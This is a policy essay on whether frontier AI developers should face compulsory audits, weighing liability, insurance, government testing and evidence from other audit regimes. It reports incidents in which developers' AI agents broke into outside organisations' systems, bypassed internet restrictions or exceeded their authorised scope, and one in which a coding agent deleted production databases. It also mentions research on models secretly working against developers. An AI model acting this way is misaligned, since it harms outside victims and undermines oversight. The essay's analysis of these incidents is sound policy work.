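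California has begun to use its purchasing power in a more limited way. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which aims to ensure that state contractors meet rigorous privacy and security standards, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest because it only gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for vendors. According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*, vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These priorities do not include catastrophic risk, and a vendor's attestation about its own safeguards is not an independent audit.

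Even a strict purchasing rule would miss developers that sell nothing to the government. It would also miss a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, because officials could use the model without a contract. A developer that sells to the government might keep a separate, well-guarded version for officials. If the contract covered only that version, the auditor would learn little about the models the company uses internally or sells to everyone else. Purchasing rules can give auditors early customers and practice, but they replace a mandate only for companies that need government business, and only when the contracts cover the whole company.

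### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

Dean Ball proposed a larger reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would not need to reward companies for taking part, because companies could not opt out. Licensed private regulators would compete for clients, which would give them a reason to find cheap and effective methods, but also a reason to be lenient. To prevent leniency, the government would set the outcomes the regulators must achieve and withdraw licences from those that fail.

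California's SB 813 began close to Ball's plan. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the April 2025 version would have given certified developers an affirmative defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. Another early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators not to set expectations too early about who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort.

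A serious flaw in rewarding certification with protection from lawsuits is that it can make developers less careful. If an easily won certificate halved the share of the loss that the developer in the earlier illustration expects to pay, that developer would stop spending on precautions altogether.

A demanding certificate would avoid this, but the developer might not want it. The developer spends $35 million a year on care and expects to pay $50 million for harm, so complete protection from liability is worth at most $85 million a year to it. It would refuse a standard that cost $150 million but accept one that cost $80 million. The $80 million standard would cut the total cost to society from $535 million to about $280 million, although victims would receive nothing from the developer. Developers value protection from liability least when they expect to pay little for harm anyway, so a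 legislature that thinks most AI harm is unpriced shouldn't expect this reward to achieve very much.

#### What SB 813 gives an audited developer

Legislators removed both forms of protection before passing the bill, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains one sentence on how an audit affects a lawsuit against a company over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer gets no immunity or presumption of reasonable care, and the burden of proof does not shift.

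The practical benefit is probably small. Courts might well have considered a careful audit anyway, since it bears on whether a developer took reasonable care. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the wording doesn't favour either side, so a developer could cite an audit to show that it was careful, and a victim could cite the same audit to show that the developer knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. The weak reward avoids the danger that a shallow audit will protect a careless company, but it also gives developers little reason to volunteer for audits.

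Audits are voluntary under the act. The state's Government Operations Agency must recognise auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk as IVOs. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and they may accept market-rate fees from developers as long as the fees don't depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it need not report what it found at any developer. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission write a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard". The final act instead requires the agency to consider existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs.

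AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, anyone in California who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and the remedies for any deficiencies. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors to the agency, according to CalMatters.

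BSA, a software trade association, objected that the state should decide whether and where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern the verifiers. That order would avoid creating an official profession that has little work. But a legislature that might want a mandate later has a reason to start with the auditors, because it can't enforce an audit requirement if nobody is qualified to do the audits.

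#### From a reward to a mandate

Governor Newsom of California soon wanted more than a voluntary scheme. Nine days after signing the two acts, he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the auditor registry from January 2029 to December 2027. He also asked for advice, within two months, on whether to require large developers to host IVOs in their laboratories and have the IVOs verify their safety frameworks. The advice was also to cover a "kill switch" for frontier models, which IVOs would test regularly, and the reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

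The resulting recommendations would in effect mandate audits. The California governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state should set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The Illinois law does not clearly provide for either. Under the proposal, California could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order.

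Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the regulatory markets proposal, was one of the four experts who advised on the report, which divides work between the state and private verifiers much as her proposal does. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report asks California to consider letting officials assign auditors to developers, which would depart from a free market. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. Assignment would remove much of that pressure, but also some of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators inventive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit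 and fund evaluators, partly because developers now choose who assesses them.

None of this is law yet. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted the bills and that Newsom wanted legislators to pass them before he leaves office. California changed its plan before its voluntary scheme had time to produce results, so the change reflects alarm about the summer's incidents and is weak evidence about whether rewards work.

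Some developers are already inviting evaluators in without a legal reward. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Most evaluators had much less access a year earlier. But OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, and ITPro attributes them to political pressure. If developers grant this access partly because they fear a mandate, they could withdraw some of it once the fear passes.

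### Testing by the government

A government can also test models itself. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. A developer that knows about a danger and prefers not to fix it can therefore decline to take part.

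Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to each covered model before its first release and before they deploy a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

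This would impose a release hold, which the audit mandates in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act do not. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after it followed the NSA's recommendations, so it could not ignore an unfavourable report. It could also deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. That protects developers from an agency that never finishes its work, but a badly staffed agency would then allow the release of dangerous models without a complete review. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have about two reviews in progress at a time, or about three if it always used the extension. Frequent updates could raise that number a lot, depending on what counts as a substantial modification.

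Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is convincing for some tests. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need to know which details are hard to find and which would work. A government has good reason not to share those details with several private firms. Clearances matter much less for an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own release procedure.

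Stein and colleagues offer a more general way to divide the work. They studied nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. They found that public bodies are more involved when:

- the audit requires sensitive information;
- it is costly to verify whether a company follows the rules;
- the risks are uncertain;
- failures could seriously harm third parties;
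- a few companies dominate the market.

Public bodies develop aviation audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, where the stakes are lower, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

Frontier AI meets all five conditions to some degree, but the degree varies across the parts of an audit. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight would do most audits of governance and security, as well as tests that need only a user's access. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, public bodies might need hundreds of employees for their share of the work, which could be funded by a mix of taxes and industry fees.

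Stein and colleagues show who does the auditing in other industries, but they did not directly measure how effective the nine regimes are. They assumed that a regime works better when the auditor suits the risk. Their advice on dangerous information is persuasive even without that assumption. They acknowledge that their estimate of hundreds of staff is only a rough first approximation.

Government testing would therefore replace only part of an audit. An NSA team might establish that a new model cannot help a terrorist build a weapon, but the same model could become dangerous a month later if the company weakened its safeguards or let the weights be stolen. Gottheimer's bill would bring the testers back only if the company substantially modified the model. Someone else would have to check how the company behaves between releases, a job the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act give to private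 auditors.

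## Do developers already pay for the harm they cause?

Audits and government tests are much less necessary if developers already expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. In the earlier illustration, a developer that expected to bear half of any loss took nearly enough care, while one that expected to bear a tenth took far too little. Nobody has measured the share that real developers expect to bear. An estimate would have to count delayed products and lost customers as well as compensation.

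Until 2026, people argued mostly from theory about whether developers already pay for the harm they cause. Then several developers' own AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission.

### Three sets of intrusions and who paid

Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July and disclosed it on the 16th, before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. By the time OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably the attackers, Hugging Face had already discovered the harm and started paying to repair it.

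Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI. Instead, he asked it for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) says he told CNN that his company, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish for long court battles with the largest developers. He said only that the two companies were having good talks. The sum might well exceed Hugging Face's own losses, so if OpenAI paid it, this harm would no longer count as unpriced.

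The second victim was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent got into the agency's statistics portal in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. Agency staff then confirmed the weakness, searched their logs and took the portal offline, and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Australian taxpayers paid for this work, at least at first.

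Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the breach's impact "relatively minor". OpenAI apologised and found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not written to report it.

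Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It had checked its records after OpenAI's admission. Neither the clean-up costs nor any compensation seems to be public. The visible consequence for Anthropic was delay. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

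Hugging Face was the only victim to detect the intruder itself. The other cases came to light because developers searched their own records, and they might not have searched if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Developers pay nothing for harm that nobody discovers. To use invented numbers, suppose half of such intrusions come to light, a third of those victims demand payment, and they recover 60 percent of their losses. The developer then pays a tenth of the damage, even if it never wins a case and has no special legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry they would welcome compulsory incident reporting, which would raise the share of intrusions that come to light more directly than an annual audit would.

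The incident has already cost OpenAI some money. It has notified more than 100 organisations, and Information Age reports that the company is spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for other incidents. Two days of that spending equals the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation. OpenAI can expect similar costs after any future incident, which gives it some reason to take care.

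The prospect of paying damages did not give OpenAI enough reason to pause its evaluation last spring. OpenAI saw warning signs in late May and let the evaluation run (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Its staff may have recognised the danger and thought a pause too expensive, which would be the problem Pigou described. But they may simply have misjudged the danger, and then higher damages would have helped less than an outsider who took the signs seriously.

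### Lawsuits and official investigations

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue agents. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

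LASST makes nearly the same argument as Pigou in its lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". But LASST is seeking a court order and no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. If LASST wins, OpenAI may have to change how it develops agents, which could be expensive, but Hugging Face will receive nothing. Future victims may gain more from AB 316, a California law the complaint relies on, which bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted on its own.

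Officials have acted faster than victims. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then opened its own investigation (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California has since sued, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

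An investigation takes up managers' time, but it can lead to a penalty only if the developer broke a law. Australia's taskforce is checking whether OpenAI broke any, and government sources consider this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. If those sources are right, a developer could enter a government system without permission and owe no fine. The government plans heavier penalties in a law it hopes to pass in early 2027.

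Developers pay much more when the claimants are easy to identify. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over books it had copied from pirate libraries. Copyright owners can claim damages within a set range without proving a loss, and a class action let them share legal costs. A small company that has to clean up its servers usually has neither advantage.

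Developers also face legal scrutiny over harm to their own users. In June 2026, before anyone knew about the intrusions, a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI about matters including the safety of minors. OpenAI responded by pointing to new parental controls, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. Developers therefore probably pay for a fair share of the harm to copyright owners, some of the harm to their users, and a much smaller share of the harm to strangers.

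### What the insurers' exclusions mean

Many people cite insurers' behaviour as evidence that AI risk is unpriced. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the clauses. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

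Insurers that ask permission to exclude AI claims may not go on to exclude them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked for. Cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, but they often cap the cover at a low figure. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a policy that pays up to $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

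Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, and an exclusion does not cancel anyone's liability. If a court orders a rich developer to pay $100 million and its insurer refuses to cover it, the developer pays the whole sum, which gives it more reason to be careful than full insurance would. The exclusions are therefore weaker evidence for a mandate than they first appear. They could also hurt developers, because a business that can't insure its use of AI may buy less of it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for policies that would make insurance speed up adoption instead.

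Developers can buy only limited insurance against the harm they cause. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That is a twentieth of the $1 billion loss that Illinois and other states call catastrophic. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such insurance, so he has an interest in advertising the shortage. But an Aon executive has likewise said that the industry could absorb one loss of about $400 million but not thousands of claims from one provider's error.

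With limits this low, insurers have little reason to inspect a developer for dangers that could cost $10 billion. They do test models before writing the small policies, and Hindustan Times describes the result as a de facto audit. Insurers can use these tests to price the risk of faulty products, but at present the tests are little help in pricing the risk of disasters.

### Why developers held back

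The best evidence that developers already have strong incentives to prevent harm is that they repeatedly stopped profitable work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it paused further training and other work with its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

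Delays like these can cost far more than a fine. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, a three-month delay costs $250 million in revenue, or 250 times the Illinois penalty for a first violation. A developer that expects an accident to cause such a delay will spend a lot to prevent the accident.

It is harder to say what OpenAI feared. The August pause came about two weeks after 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop some of its testing, so fear of regulation is a plausible explanation, though its staff had also just learned how badly their controls had failed. Ordinary commercial caution could be enough to explain what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in April an AI coding agent deleted a software company's production databases in nine seconds. OpenAI would have had a reason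 to fix that kind of fault even if it cared nothing for outsiders. A better test of its concern for outsiders would be how it handles a model that obeys its paying customers perfectly and helps a few of them attack other people.

Conviction seems most plausible at Anthropic, which has made safety a large part of its public identity. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

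A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless rival takes the lead, outsiders may be in more danger than before. But after the change, even a sincere developer may underspend on safety when a rival is close, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. Anthropic did pause work that summer, but only on certain evaluations and training environments, and only for several weeks.

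#### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI matched Amodei's pledge to admit embedded outside evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations two months later. Three days after Amodei made his proposal, OpenAI backed part of the FRONTIER Act, and CBS News notes that OpenAI had already supported some state AI laws. A company that expects regulation can gain by volunteering for terms it finds acceptable, so the pledges are consistent with both conviction and fear of regulation.

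The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

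David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the accord. According to Hindustan Times, he argues that if staff report a safety issue internally under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny executives the insurance that protects them from personal liability. That threat could make executives fix problems sooner, but it could equally make them discourage staff from writing problems down, which would leave the auditor with less to find.

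None of this affected every developer. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns but implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The accord's signatories include the leading American companies, which already had the most to lose from a scandal, but not Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

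#### Customers and investors

OpenAI's sales apparently rose after July, when they should have fallen if business customers punished developers for harming outsiders. The Business Times put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026), and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Axios relied on unnamed sources, so its figure may be too high. OpenAI also released a major new model in September, and its sales might have grown even faster without the incidents. Still, there is no sign of customers leaving in large numbers, which fits the earlier argument that customers pay mainly for their own safety.

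Investors may put more pressure on developers than customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and a founder of an AI insurance company told the Wall Street Journal that these plans have drawn attention to gaps in the companies' insurance. Shareholders who might lose money in a $10 billion lawsuit have a reason to ask about the danger, even if the victims are strangers. But they have no such reason to ask about harms for which the developer isn't liable.

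### Whether developers could pay for a catastrophe

Even if courts and customers held developers fully responsible, developers would still need enough money to pay for the harm. The two statutory thresholds for a catastrophe are $1 billion in property damage or 50 casualties. These are roughly consistent if all 50 people die, because the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, or about $650 million for 50 deaths.

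The table shows how long a developer would take to earn revenue equal to various losses. It uses the $70 billion in revenue reported for OpenAI and the $500 million at which a company becomes a large frontier developer in Illinois. Anthropic would take about as long as OpenAI, since its annualised revenue at the end of July was more than $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

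| Loss | Developer earning $70 billion a year | Developer earning $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 days | 2 years |
| $10 billion | 7 weeks | 20 years |
| $100 billion | 17 months | 200 years |
| $1 trillion | 14 years | 2,000 years |

A company's revenue overstates what it can pay for harm, because the company spends much of that money on staff and computing. It could also raise money by selling shares or borrowing. OpenAI was seeking new investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). However, few investors would pay that price after a disaster.

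The largest developers could therefore pay for a loss well above the statutory threshold, perhaps up to $100 billion. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies already face potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. For losses these companies could cover, the main uncertainty is whether anyone would make them pay. But a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold might not be able to cover even $1 billion.

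No company could pay for the worst disasters. By the transport department's figure, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion. A company worth $1.4 trillion could cover only about 11 percent of that, even if its entire value went to the victims. Lawsuits and ordinary insurance can't make a developer take the other 89 percent into account, although its managers might do so out of conscience.

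### Evidence that would settle the question

Settlements would be the most direct evidence of whether developers pay for the harm they cause. If OpenAI compensated Hugging Face, Services Australia and most of the other organisations it notified, including for staff time, advocates of a mandate would have to concede that developers pay for a large share of ordinary harm to outsiders. Compensation for only the few victims who threatened to sue would suggest that developers pay for only a small share. Companies often keep settlements confidential, so a regulator or auditor might have to collect the totals.

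Developers can't yet buy $1 billion of insurance. If insurers begin to sell it and charge careless developers much more than careful ones, the case for requiring audits will weaken, at least for losses up to the policy limit.

Evidence of how developers behave when a rival is ahead is the hardest to get. One encouraging example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. When the news broke, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had already overtaken OpenAI's best released model on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits, several investigations and talk of new federal laws, which could have made a release more dangerous to the company than a few months in second place. A similar decision by a developer that was under little legal or political pressure and was losing customers to a less careful rival would be much stronger evidence that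 a mandate is unnecessary.

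## Do required audits reduce harm?

Even if developers pay for too little of the harm they cause, requiring audits is worthwhile only if the audits change what developers do. No frontier developer has yet undergone a legally required audit, so most of the evidence comes from other industries. The best evidence is an experiment in India that compared two ways of running the same compulsory audit of factory pollution.

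### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

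*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced very unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. When independent engineers repeated the readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, they found 59 percent above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only 7 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

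The researchers then worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in two industrial regions. For two years, those plants had audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
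- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of all readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors.

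Average pollution at plants under the new rules also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

This is unusually strong evidence that a well-designed mandate reduces harm more than a badly designed one. It doesn't compare audits with no audits, because the other plants still had to undergo audits under the old rules. Those old audits may have achieved almost nothing. The regulator considered them too unreliable to act on, and industry went to court to have the requirement scrapped because the regulator didn't follow up on the reports. Duflo and colleagues also tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. They regard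 the changes as complementary, since higher fees alone, for instance, would not stop a plant from paying its auditor extra on the side.

#### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

In the year before the study, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants, so an accurate report was a real threat to them. No AI regulator has a comparable record of enforcement.

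Pollution also has a numerical limit, and two competent engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings. Two experts might honestly disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate, and their disagreement would not show that either was lenient. But a second team could rerun a sample of the tests a developer claims to have passed, or look at the same records of release decisions. The lesson from Gujarat therefore applies better to compliance audits, like the one in Illinois, than to judgments of whether safeguards are adequate.

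Re-checks deter a dishonest auditor only if detection costs enough. If a false report gains the auditor G, and inspectors catch it with probability q, honesty pays when the loss F from detection satisfies

q·F > G, which means F > G/q

Suppose a lenient report wins an auditor a contract renewal worth $2 million in profit, and inspectors re-check one audit in five. Even if a re-check always exposes a false report, being caught must cost the auditor more than $10 million to make leniency unprofitable on average. Losing a licence might cost a large firm that much, but a small firm with one client may have far less to lose.

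### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit mandate can fail because of the way it is written. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix or drop a biased tool.

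For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these summaries. The students found 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted one. Only 13 employers had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose managers weigh the tool's score alongside other information can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Employers also had reason to avoid posting a report, since a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Employers that posted nothing risked a fine only if somebody noticed, and the fine was at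 most $1,500 per violation.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, that New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants rarely know what software rejected them, so a system that relied on their complaints was unlikely to work. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that the city drew the law too narrowly to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

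Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Few companies exceed the thresholds for computing power and revenue, so an attorney general can list them without waiting for complaints. Illinois can also fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, whereas New York City can't fine an employer for a poor ratio. But a developer could define a dangerous capability in its framework so narrowly that its models never have one, much as employers took advantage of the word "substantially".

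### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to a frontier AI mandate, because it requires a few very large technology companies to pay for yearly audits of how they manage risks to the public. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company picks its own auditor, and most chose large accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

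The companies published their first audit reports in late 2024, and the auditors found faults. Many of the overall opinions were negative, which takes only a single failed obligation. A platform then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. This at least forces platforms to respond, though their responses can be weak.

The auditors had no settled benchmark for broad duties such as taking reasonable and effective measures against risks, so they relied on the platforms' own interpretations. Some also declined to give an opinion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating, so their audits left out some of the most contested questions. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned that traditional audit firms would standardise the work and crowd out more ambitious methods.

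There seems to be no study of whether these audits made any platform safer. The audits contributed little to the Commission's first fine under the act, which was €120 million against X in December 2025 over its verification badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. Audits might help more with failures that outsiders can't see, which are common in frontier AI, but the European experience doesn't yet show this.

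### Inspecting the auditors

In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors' readings. American auditors of listed companies have faced similar checks since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects samples of their work.

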